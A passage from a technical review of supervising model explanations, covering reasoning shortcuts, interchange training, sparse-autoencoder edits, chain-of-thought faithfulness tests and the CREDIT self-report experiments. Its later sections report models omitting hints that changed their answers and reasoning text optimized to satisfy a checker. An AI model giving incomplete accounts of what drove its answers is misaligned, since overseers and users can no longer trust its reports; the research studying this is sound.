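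| Added to the labels and the rule | Maps left, including the right one |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 |
| Reconstruction | 4 |
| Concept labels for $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | 4 |
| Reconstruction, and concept labels for $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | 1 |
| Separate reading of each bit | 2 |
| Separate reading, and concept labels for $(0,0)$ | 1 |

Requiring perfect reconstruction leaves four maps: the correct one, the swap, the negation of both bits, and the swap combined with the negation. Reading each bit separately rules out the two maps that involve a swap, and a concept label for a single pair of bits then rules out the negation. With the XOR of three bits, the number of maps is much larger. There are 65,536 that fit the labels, and 576 of these also allow perfect reconstruction. Ruling out the 575 wrong ones would take concept labels for six of the eight combinations.

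Changing the rule can help more than adding labels. The rule $y = 2A + B$ gives each pair its own label and leaves no reasoning shortcuts. The rule $y = A + B$ lets a network confuse $(0,1)$ with $(1,0)$ unless it reads the two inputs separately. Even then, nearly correct labels guarantee less than perfect ones. In a result reviewed by Marconato and colleagues, the bound on the concept error for two inputs shrinks only with the square root of the label error, so a label error of 1% is compatible with a concept error on the order of 10%.

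All 16 maps for two-bit XOR compute the same label for every image. The labels therefore fix the model in the sense used so far and leave only the meaning of its concepts undetermined. This ambiguity is harmless until someone interprets the concepts or uses them with a different rule. Suppose a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights always stops correctly. If engineers then reuse it in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive at pedestrians. One possible repair is to add the rule that red and green lights never appear together, so that a network could no longer report a pedestrian as a red light when the light is green.

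### Which supervision removes the wrong concepts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, tested whether models learn reasoning shortcuts even when the training data cover every combination. They trained three neuro-symbolic systems on three-bit XOR and kept 30 nearly perfect runs of each. Every run learned a reasoning shortcut when the systems read the bits together, but none did when they read each bit separately. The result for separate reading agrees with the counting argument if the same network reads all three bits, because negating all three changes the XOR. With only two bits, this shortcut would still have been possible, because negating both leaves the XOR unchanged.

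When the data was less complete, reading concepts separately was not enough. The table shows results for DeepProbLog, which computes label probabilities from concept probabilities and a logical rule. All the models in the table read concepts separately.

| Task | Supervision | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits, 16 of 100 pairs | Labels | 85.1% | 0.1% |
| Sum of two digits, 16 of 100 pairs | Labels, reconstruction, entropy penalty, some concept labels | 95.4% | 96.2% |
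| Three digit pairs | Sums | 68.1% | 0.0% |
| Three digit pairs | Products | 100.0% | 37.6% |
| Three digit pairs | Sums and products | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Driving scenes, 21 concepts | Labels | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| Driving scenes, 21 concepts | Labels and concept labels | 68.2% | 60.5% |

In the first task, half of the training pairs contained only even digits and half only odd ones, so a network could swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still get the sums right. No remedy worked reliably alone. The successful combination included an entropy penalty, which encourages the network to use all concept values equally often. The same combination raised concept F1 to 98.5% in a second system but only to 47.2% in a third, where an extra neural layer predicted the labels.

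Sums and products worked well together because they determine two numbers up to their order, and a digit that appears in two different pairs can settle the order. Adding a second task requires no concept labels, but the task must use the same concepts, and such tasks may be hard to find outside arithmetic. On the driving scenes, concept labels improved the concepts and slightly lowered label accuracy. A network trained only on concept labels reached just 60.3% concept F1, so part of the difficulty was recognizing the concepts.

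Without concept labels, one can train several networks and compare the concepts they learn. If the task labels and the rule allow only one map from inputs to concepts, networks that fit perfectly must learn the same concepts. Disagreement among such networks therefore shows that the concepts are underdetermined, but networks can also agree on the same wrong concepts.

### Learning the rule as well

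Ordinary concept bottlenecks learn the rule from data, which constrains the model far less than giving it the rule. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) consider the task of predicting whether the sum of two digits is odd. With digits from 0 to 4, there are 64 reasoning shortcuts if the rule is given and about 100,000 if the model learns it. Bortolotti and colleagues don't count merely renaming the concepts as an error, as long as the learned rule undoes it.

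If no wrong combination of concepts and rule fits the labels, every model that fits them perfectly provably recovers the right concepts and rule, up to renaming. The proof assumes that the concepts determine the label, that each input determines its concepts, and that a model can't become more confident in a label by splitting probability between concepts that imply different labels.

The experiments match the theory. When the task was to predict the sum itself, which leaves no reasoning shortcuts, an ordinary concept bottleneck trained on labels alone reached 99% concept F1 and learned the right rule. When the task was only to predict whether the sum was odd, the same kind of model reached 90% label F1 but only 9% concept F1.

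Another test left out every pair with an even digit first and an odd digit second. A model can fit all the remaining pairs by outputting 1 for an odd digit and 0 for an even one, then subtracting the second number from the first. On the missing pairs, this gives $-1$, which is wrong. A bottleneck trained on labels alone had a label F1 of 99% on familiar pairs and 1% on the missing ones. Complete concept labels let the model read the digits, which raised F1 on the missing pairs to 40%, but the training data still didn't determine the rule for those pairs. Supervising both the concepts and the rule raised that F1 to 97%.

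Known differences between groups can also restrict a model's concepts. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which an observed attribute, such as the hospital, changes how often each concept occurs. Two models that fit all the observed groups differ only by a transformation of the concepts, and the assumptions about the groups limit which transformations are possible. For example, if the supervisor knows that the hospital affects only concept $A$, the model can't swap $A$ and $B$. It could still negate $A$ unless the supervisor also knows which hospital has more of it.

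### Swapping internal states

*Interchange intervention training* constrains the steps of a computation inside the network, whereas a bottleneck constrains one layer. Geiger, Wu and colleagues proposed it in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). The supervisor draws a causal diagram of the desired computation and assigns each variable in the diagram to a part of the network.

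Take a diagram that computes XOR in two steps:

$$P = A \text{ OR } B, \qquad Q = A \text{ AND } B, \qquad y = P \text{ AND NOT } Q.$$

Suppose the supervisor assigns $Q$ to one hidden neuron. A training step can then go as follows:

1. Run the network on a *source* input, $(0,1)$, and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run the network on a *base* input, $(1,1)$, but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
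3. Compare the output with what the diagram predicts. The base input gives $P = 1$ and the source gives $Q = 0$, so the output should be 1. Without the swap it would be 0.

*On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) defines the total loss as the ordinary task loss plus $\lambda$ times the loss on such swaps. It describes a narrower version, an internal counterpart of a mask, in which the source differs from the base only in features that shouldn't matter, so the swap should leave the output unchanged.

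Swaps can create internal states that no input produces. If the base is $(0,0)$ and the source for $Q$ is $(1,1)$, the diagram has $P = 0$ and $Q = 1$, although two bits can't both be 1 when neither bit is 1. The diagram still requires an output of 0. Interchange training provides targets at internal states that labels never cover, much as an off-data explanation target does at inputs outside the data.

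According to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), a swap loss of zero guarantees that the diagram is a valid simplified description of the network. It also notes that assigning the variables to different parts of the network can change the result.

This assignment matters even more when a variable may be spread over many neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines swaps for this case that apply an invertible translation to the network's internal state, swap a coordinate of the translated state, and translate the result back.

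If any invertible translation is allowed, the constraint rules out almost nothing. Suppose a hidden layer with at least three neurons has a different activation pattern for each of the four XOR inputs, and the network gets all the labels right. We can choose a translation that gives each of these patterns the correct values of $P$ and $Q$, along with a third coordinate that distinguishes the inputs. If a swap produces a new combination of coordinates, the translation can send it back to any unused activation pattern that makes the network output the label the diagram requires. Only finitely many combinations arise, while infinitely many patterns normally lead to each label, so we can find such a translation. The network then passes every swap test, whether or not anything in it resembles OR or AND. It would also pass with a different diagram for XOR.

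Interchange training avoids this problem if the supervisor chooses the translation in advance or limits it to a narrow family, such as selecting whole neurons. If training can also adjust the translation freely, a swap loss of zero shows little more than that the labels are right.

### Many explanations of one small network

Selecting whole neurons is a strong restriction, but it doesn't single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then searched for explanations in two ways.

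First they looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates whose values match the activations. Each circuit had 535.8 interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500. Next they started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that responded to swaps exactly as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

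Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches with an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. These counts are lower bounds because the search skipped denser circuits.

In these experiments, several explanations can fit one fixed network. Most of the earlier examples had the reverse problem, with several models fitting one explanation. A network trained with interchange training can therefore match the supervisor's diagram perfectly and match a rival diagram just as well. Training on several tasks helped here too. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell with each added gate up to about four gates, then leveled off.

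Exhaustive counts like these are possible only for tiny networks. Méloux and colleagues could search only the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and they found 3,209 valid circuits there. The number of valid circuits in a language model is unknown.

### Editing features in language models

For language models, researchers often describe internal states with *sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features drawn from thousands. They typically choose features whose activity correlates with a behavior and edit those features to change the behavior. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that observing this correlation doesn't in general determine what the edit will do.

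The argument from the two-feature example also applies to internal activations. If two activations are equal in all observed prompts and the output equals their shared value, $F_z(h) = h_1 + z(h_1 - h_2)$ fits the observations for any number $z$. An edit that raises only $h_1$ by 0.1 changes the output by $0.1(1 + z)$, which could be any number. Guo and colleagues generalize this using the *span* of the differences between observed activations. If the average edit lies outside this span, functions that agree on every observation can give the edit any average effect. Correlations, class averages and linear probes have this limitation because they use only the observed activations and outputs.

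A limit on curvature doesn't help here, because the term that Guo and colleagues add is linear and so has no curvature. Such a limit worked in the earlier quadratic family because the supervisor already knew the gradient on the data. The model's gradient supplies the missing information, and anyone with access to the model can compute it with one backward pass per prompt.

The limitation applied to almost every edit in the data. Each group of comparable prompts contained at most eleven prompts, so the observed activations spanned at most ten dimensions. The typical steering edit lay almost entirely outside that span, though more prompts would widen it.

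In one example, chosen after the main analysis, the language model Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Switching off the feature that a standard discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability, while switching off the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. Across four model-autoencoder pairings, gradients correctly predicted the direction of such changes in 91–97% of cases where there was an effect. A linear probe was right in only 17–35% of them, which is worse than guessing.

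Training a feature to be active at the right times is therefore not enough to make it control a behavior. The training also has to constrain the gradient with respect to the feature or the effect of editing it.

### Building attributions into a language model

Madsen and colleagues' language model, Steerling-8B, has explanations built into its structure. It places a layer of concepts between the main network and the final layer that scores each possible word. The final layer is linear, so if the internal state $h$ is a sum of concept parts $h_i$ and a remainder $r$, the score of word $y$ is

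$$h \cdot W_y = \sum_i h_i \cdot W_y + r \cdot W_y,$$

where $W_y$ is the list of weights for that word. This gives each concept an exact contribution to the score. To amplify or suppress a concept, one edits its part of the sum.

The design also defines what it means for an input word to be absent, which Shapley values leave to convention. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model trained to fill in words hidden from a text, so it has a learned way to represent a missing word. Removing a word to measure its effect therefore doesn't create an unfamiliar input.

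Madsen and colleagues extracted over 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained an annotator model that labeled more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) with these concepts. The meaning of each concept therefore depends on how well the annotator applies it.

The concept layer appears to reduce performance only modestly. It accounts for 4% of the model's 8 billion parameters. In experiments across three orders of magnitude of computing power, adding it made training slightly less efficient, but this loss did not grow with scale. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. The scaling experiments are better evidence of the layer's effect because they compare models with and without concepts, while the benchmark comparison also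 reflects differences in training.

An exact sum does not by itself determine how much credit each concept deserves. Adding any vector $v$ to one concept's part and subtracting it from the remainder changes that concept's contribution but leaves every word's score the same. To settle the split, earlier concept models with an unlabeled channel used concept labels and a penalty that kept the channel at right angles to the named concepts. In Steerling-8B, the share of the prediction that passed through concepts instead of the remainder grew with scale, but part of the prediction still bypassed them.

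The sum also covers only what happens after the main network has run. It shows how much the concept "medical advice" contributed to the next word, but not which computation activated that concept. If a hospital's letterhead always accompanied medical advice in the training text, the network could activate the concept from the letterhead alone, and the contributions would still add up exactly.

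## Supervising the written explanations of language models

An attribution is computed from the model, but a language model's written explanation is a second output, alongside its answer. Training the model to match a target explanation constrains the words it writes, but it constrains how the model reaches its answer only if the answer depends on those words.

Suppose a model reads a question $q$, writes a *rationale* $r$ (its stated reasons or steps) and then gives an answer $a$. The probability of the whole output is

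$$P(r, a \mid q) = P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, r).$$

Target rationales train the first factor. The second determines whether the answer depends on the rationale, because the model can use both the question and the rationale to produce it. As in the two-feature example, the two always agree in the training data, so a model could get the right answer from either. Testing the model on an input unlike the training data, such as a question paired with an altered rationale, can show which one it uses. If the model writes its explanation after the answer, the answer can't depend on the explanation, and training relies on the assumption that whatever caused the answer also shapes the explanation.

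### Imitating rationales

The simplest approach is to train a model to imitate rationales from people or from a stronger model. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) reports that training on human explanations can improve accuracy and reduce the data needed, but that researchers rarely compare the many methods with one another. Better accuracy doesn't show that the model reaches its answers through the steps it has learned to write.

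Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this by training networks on the wrong rationales. The networks learned to find paths through mazes from examples that listed the steps of a standard search algorithm before the path, so a program could check every step. A second training set paired each maze with the steps for a different maze. On new mazes of the same type, networks found a correct path 10.0% of the time after training without steps, 79.9% with correct steps and 83.3% with swapped steps. The network trained on swapped steps reached this accuracy without ever writing a full sequence of steps that was valid for the maze it was solving.

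Relevant steps matter more when a problem requires a long calculation. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with synthetic school mathematics problems. After training on steps from unrelated problems, a model solved nearly every problem of up to four operations but only 20% of those with fifteen, compared with 98.8% after training on correct steps. On problems longer than any in training, it scored about 17%, barely above the 15% from always answering zero. Lightly scrambling the training steps, however, did not reduce accuracy. On the longest problems, a model trained on scrambled steps scored 60.1%, against 58.0% with clean steps, although none of its written solutions passed the checker.

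### Editing the text

Researchers can also test a finished model by changing its rationale and checking whether its answer changes. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), deleting the rationale changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 model-dataset pairs. Substituting an incorrect rationale changed more answers, including over half of every model's answers on one task. The models rarely needed the rationale to reach their answer, but an incorrect one could still change it.

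When corrupting a rationale changes a model's answer, the model may have been copying the answer from the rationale, as Garcia (2026) found in *The Last Word Often Wins*. Rationales for school mathematics problems usually end by stating the answer. Corrupting the last third of these rationales lowered a small model's accuracy by 76 percentage points, but by only 4 points when Garcia first deleted the sentence stating the answer. In another set of problems, whose rationales did not restate the answer at the end, corrupting the early steps lowered accuracy by 77 points, so models can use intermediate steps when there is no answer to copy.

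An unchanged answer after an edit to the reasoning is ambiguous too. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserted errors and irrelevant text partway through models' reasoning and let the models continue. The models usually recovered the right answer, often after writing phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". A model that repairs an error has used the text even though its answer stays the same, so interpreting an edit requires reading what the model writes next.

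### Rewarding correct steps

Much of the training of reasoning models uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Prominent published methods reward the final answer and largely ignore the steps. Rewarding only the answer doesn't determine whether the steps will be valid. When Valmeekam and colleagues trained a maze network this way, the share of correct paths rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those correct paths with valid steps fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In another network trained on a different type of maze, validity stayed near 98%.

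A *process reward* scores each step instead. Such a score can be demanding. Puduppully and colleagues' checker, for example, requires each step to use the right quantities as well as the right arithmetic. In one of their problems, each marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A step that adds the number of manatees where it should add the number of glands gets the right total, but the checker rejects it. Models make errors of this kind even after training only on valid steps. On the longest problems, 31.6% of correct answers followed invalid steps, and more than half of those solutions had no formatting or arithmetic errors.

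Rewarding valid steps would discourage these errors, but it assumes that the model calculates its answer from the steps. A model that found the answer some other way but wrote a correct derivation would still earn the full reward. One could test this assumption by changing a number in an early step and checking whether the later steps and the answer change to match. Garcia's results suggest that process rewards may also give too much credit to the sentence that states the answer, though he did not test this. Optimizing reasoning text against a checker can also make it less informative, because the model may learn to write whatever the checker accepts.

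### Do models mention the hints they use?

An explanation whose steps are all correct can still omit what decided the answer. To measure this, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and select the cases where the hint changes the model's answer. They then check whether the model's text acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found acknowledgment rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. These rates depend partly on how responses are classified, since three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

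Many reasoning models write a long working text before the answer that users see. A keyword search found acknowledgments of hints in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the answers. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), 11.8% of the responses that followed a misleading hint acknowledged it in neither the working text nor the answer.

A model's written reasoning can affect its answer even if it never mentions a hint that influenced the model. The hint might lead the model to write a one-sided argument, which then determines the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports evidence of this indirect effect in reasoning that never mentions the hint. A reader would still not learn about the hint from such reasoning.

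Models also do poorly when asked directly what would change their answers. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested ten vision-language models on partial inputs, such as a film's plot summary without its poster. The models predicted what they would answer with the missing part, then received it and answered again. Answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input. For film genres, the median rate of change was 70.1%, while the median predicted rate was at most 9.6% on any task. The prompt told models that repeating their current answer was acceptable, which explains some of the gap. Removing that wording for two models raised the median predicted rate on film genres from 10.3% to 32.0%, but underprediction remained common.

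### Training statements about influence

The same before-and-after comparison can supply training targets. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a phrase into a question and recorded whether the answer changed. They rewarded the model for mentioning the phrase in its explanation if and only if the phrase had changed the answer. For phrases that conveyed someone's opinion, the correlation between influence on the answer and mention in the explanation rose from near zero to 0.66 in one model and 0.61 in another. Models trained only to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a phrase had influenced their answer learned to do so, but their explanations still tended to leave the phrase out.

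Cheah and colleagues computed the influence labels once, before training, so the labels could become wrong if training changed the model's answers. The researchers caution that some of the measured improvement may come from answers shifting toward the old labels.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses a second model, the *simulator*, to judge a model's reasoning. The simulator reads the reasoning and predicts what the first model would answer to a related question, such as the same question without a hint. Training favors reasoning that leads to a correct prediction. On one dataset, the share of hint-influenced answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The gains were much smaller, about 2 points, when the related question was a more general variation. A score that combines detection with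 avoiding false alarms rose only from 53% to 57% for hints *against* an answer, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favor of one.

### The CREDIT experiments

Both methods train the explanation or the reasoning, which users may not see. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced CREDIT, which instead trains a statement in the final answer. Each prompt asks the model to end with a line that names any supplied information its answer depends on, or reads "none".

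To label a response, the researchers ask the same question four more times without the supplied information. Suppose a user suggests that the answer is X:

- The suggestion is *influential* if the model answers X with the suggestion but at most once in the four tries without it.
- It is *non-influential* if the model doesn't answer X with the suggestion, or answers X at least three times without it.
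- If the model answers X with the suggestion and exactly twice without it, the researchers discard the case.

They then rewrite the last line of the original response to match the label, leave the reasoning and answer unchanged, and fine-tune the model on the edited response. The labels need no human annotation. The training data cover user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI.

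Before training anything, Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions with user suggestions. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of influential suggestions a model credits and the share of non-influential suggestions it does not credit, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Model | Credited when influential | Credited when non-influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
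| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19% | 5% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 nano | 20% | 9% | 0.56 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 16% | 3% | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 3% | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Most of these models rarely credited a suggestion, even when it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini credited suggestions almost as often when they had not changed its answer as when they had.

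CREDIT improved all four open models that the researchers trained. These results are for user suggestions on a smaller test set of 105 questions.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, before → after | Influential suggestions missed | Non-influential ones credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% |
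| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 → 0.85 | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% |

The trained models scored between 0.79 and 0.81 on the 1,708 questions, above every frontier model, though the frontier models had no training for this task. Qwen3-8B scored 0.50 when trained on the same statements with shuffled labels, so learning the format was not enough to reach the higher scores.

Zhou and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning. Balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final answer. One possible cause was that the training examples still ended with the model's original last line, which often read "none". But when the researchers excluded that line from the loss, the scores barely changed (0.73 and 0.50), and the model credited none of the 52 influential suggestions in its final line.

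The overall scores make CREDIT look somewhat better than it is. A rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it needs no training and scores between 0.76 and 0.89, because models seldom adopt a wrong suggestion unless it influences them. In the harder cases, where the answer matches the suggestion, the rule is at chance and the trained models scored between 0.67 and 0.82, depending on the model and the set of questions. Zhou and colleagues claim that the models report accurately, not that they introspect, and these scores don't require insight into the models' own workings. A classifier given only the question and the suggested answer could predict influence fairly well, with an AUC of 0.78, which rose to 0.87 when it was also given the model's statement.

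The training carried over only partly to other kinds of information. For Qwen3-8B, balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 on answers hidden in a question's metadata, which training had not covered, but only from 0.62 to 0.63 on answers placed in the system prompt. Training on user suggestions alone lowered the model's score for crediting tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53.

Asking the question again without the suggestion is more reliable than trusting the model's statement. One extra answer reproduces the influence labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, although this figure is optimistic because that answer was one of the four used to make the label. The statement doesn't require generating another answer, so it is available to a user who sees only one response.

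### Constraints on pairs of inputs

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and suggests Canberra. One model answers Canberra with or without the suggestion, while another would answer Sydney without it. When the suggestion is present, both models could explain their answer with the same sentence about the seat of the federal government, so no target rationale for that prompt alone could distinguish them. CREDIT's labels distinguish them because the first model should write "none" and the second should credit the user.

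The label links the model's answer with the suggestion, its answer without it, and its statement, so a model can make the three consistent by changing any of them. When Zhou and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a reward similar to Cheah and colleagues', the model almost never credited a suggestion, but its accuracy during training rose from 0.63 to 0.79. If a model stops following suggestions, "none" becomes the correct statement. CREDIT's supervised training keeps the original answers, which mostly prevents this change in behavior. A wrong suggestion overturned a correct answer from Qwen3-8B in 19% of cases before training and 18% after, so training changed what the model reported but barely changed how much it relied on suggestions. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B the rate fell from 51% to 40%, so the researchers recomputed the labels from each trained model's own answers before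 scoring it.

Pairs constrain a model only for the changes that someone tests. If a user and a search tool both suggest Canberra, removing either suggestion may leave the answer unchanged because the other remains. Both suggestions would then count as non-influential, even if the model would answer Sydney without them. Detecting their joint influence requires removing both at once, and the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of sources.

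## Testing whether supervision changed what the model relies on

A model can match its explanation targets and still use the shortcut. Supervision can also raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the targets. Researchers have checked for these problems by looking for other models that fit and by training on deliberately wrong targets.

### Looking for another model that fits

Ross and colleagues designed a search for cases where nobody knows which features to mask. It begins with a network trained on labels alone. In each training example, the search masks every feature whose input gradient is at least a fraction $c$ of the largest one. A second network then trains with the 2017 penalty on those features, its largest gradients join the masks for a third network, and so on:

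$$A_0 = 0, \qquad A_{k+1} = A_k \cup M_c[\nabla_x f_k].$$

Here $f_k$ is the network trained with the masks $A_k$, and $M_c$ marks the large gradients. Ross and colleagues often set $c$ to 0.67, which typically marked 2–5% of the features. They stop training new networks when accuracy drops or the explanations no longer change. An expert then picks the network with the best reasons for its predictions.

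On the tiny color images, the first network used the corner rule, and the second learned the top-row rule without annotations. The third, penalized for using either rule, did no better than guessing. On the Iris-Cancer data, the first network relied heavily on the flower measurements, while later ones relied on them less and had higher test accuracy. With the decoy digits, one round raised test accuracy to the level for digits without gray squares. By the last round, however, the network had started to rely on the squares again in some cases, so the latest network isn't necessarily the best one.

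If the search finds a second accurate network that uses different features, the labels alone have left the model underdetermined. A failed search shows much less. Ross and colleagues write that when the search stops, it has "spanned the space of possible models", but this isn't true even in the two-feature example. Training from $(0, 0)$ gives the weights $(0.5, 0.5)$. Both gradients are equally large, so the search masks both features. With squared error and $\lambda = 1$, the next model minimizes

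$$(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2 + w_1^2 + w_2^2,$$

and its weights are $(1/3, 1/3)$. The fit is worse and the explanation still splits evenly, so the search stops, although $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both fit the labels perfectly. If the first model had been $(0.9, 0.1)$, the search would have masked only $x_1$ and found $(0, 1)$ in the next round.

The search can thus miss a good alternative that shares features with an earlier model. The penalty itself can also make a network fail if it is very strong. For the third network on the color images, Ross and colleagues raised $\lambda_1$ from 1,000 to a million, and they warn that the network's accuracy may be misleading.

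The search also can't separate models that differ only away from the data. For example, all members of the family $x_1 + c(x_1 - x_2)^2$ produce the same masks. To look for such models, one could train a second model on the same labels and explanation targets while also requiring a different output at a chosen off-data input. If this succeeds, the constraints don't determine the output there. In this family, requiring an output of 0 at $(1, 0)$ gives $c = -1$.

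### Equally good models with different attributions

The *Rashomon set* is the set of models whose loss is within a small margin of the best. It is usually too large to search completely, so two studies from 2026 instead trained ordinary models on labels alone and compared their attributions.

Thackshanaramana B trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on tabular datasets, using three random seeds, and compared their explanations on test inputs where all five models predicted the same class, which was 68% of inputs on average. For each pair of models, Thackshanaramana B ranked the features by SHAP value and counted a rank correlation below 0.5 as substantial disagreement. By this measure, 35.4% of pairs with the same predictions disagreed substantially.

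Most of the disagreement was between model types. The mean correlation was 0.676 for two tree ensembles and 0.415 for a tree ensemble and a logistic regression. Tree–linear pairs made up 40% of the comparisons but, at their reported disagreement rate of 55.6%, about 63% of the disagreements. Thackshanaramana B attributes the gap to interactions between features, which trees can represent and linear models can't. A further comparison included neural networks:

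| Pair of models | Mean rank correlation | Substantial disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 46.9% |
| Neural and tree | 0.51 | 48.8% |

Most work on explanation supervision uses neural networks, and here they disagreed with one another almost as often as trees disagreed with linear models.

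In the study's central experiment, XGBoost models (a type of tree ensemble) trained on the same data with different seeds always ranked the features identically, while XGBoost and logistic regression disagreed substantially in 61.9% of comparisons. Thackshanaramana B concludes that random variation in training explains none of this disagreement, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The main study used default settings, under which XGBoost does no random sampling, and *The Attribution Impossibility* reports that XGBoost without sampling gives the same rankings for every seed. If this experiment used the same defaults, changing the seed did not change the model, so the identical rankings don't show that random variation has no effect.

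The models were also not fully equivalent. Two models can predict the same class with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99, and logistic regression was less accurate on average than the tree ensembles (79.2% against 81.8–82.7%). Some of the disagreement therefore arises because the models compute different functions on the data, unlike $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the two-feature example. The explanation method also matters. The gap in mean correlation between tree–tree and tree–linear pairs was 0.261 with SHAP in the main study, but 0.078 with LIME on five of the datasets.

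*The Attribution Impossibility* examines variation within one model type. The researchers trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets, randomly sampling rows and features. They ranked each model's features by average absolute SHAP value and looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. A pair's *flip rate* was the share of models that ranked it in the less common order. They called a dataset unstable if any such pair had a flip rate above 10%, and 52 of the 77 (68%) were.

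This criterion can exaggerate instability in datasets with many features. With 20 models, a flip rate above 10% means at least three models. A pair with a true flip rate of only 5% would exceed that threshold by chance about 7.5% of the time. If a dataset had 20 such pairs and they varied independently, it would have a 79% chance of counting as unstable. This may partly explain why 93% of datasets with 20 or more features were unstable, compared with 35% of datasets with fewer features.

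The researchers call 68% a conservative estimate because testing 20 models often fails to detect a flip rate near the threshold. However, they give the chance of detection as 60% in one place and 32% in another, and they don't account for false alarms. The datasets came largely from a benchmark collection. When the researchers varied the tree settings on eight of them, the share of unstable datasets ranged from 50% to 75%.

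Correlated features don't always have unstable rankings. In consumer loan data, three pairs of features had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, but their rankings were stable because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. In breast cancer data, however, two measures of cell size with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%.

Neural networks were less stable than trees on the breast cancer data. For the networks, 87% of feature pairs exceeded the 10% threshold, compared with 37% for XGBoost. To check whether the SHAP approximation was responsible, the researchers recomputed the scores for one fixed network 20 times. Only 11% of pairs then exceeded the threshold, so most of the instability came from differences between networks.

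Neither study shows how much explanation targets would reduce this variation. But both show that comparing one supervised network with one unsupervised network is uninformative, because two unsupervised networks could have attributions that differ just as much.

### Random targets in visual question answering

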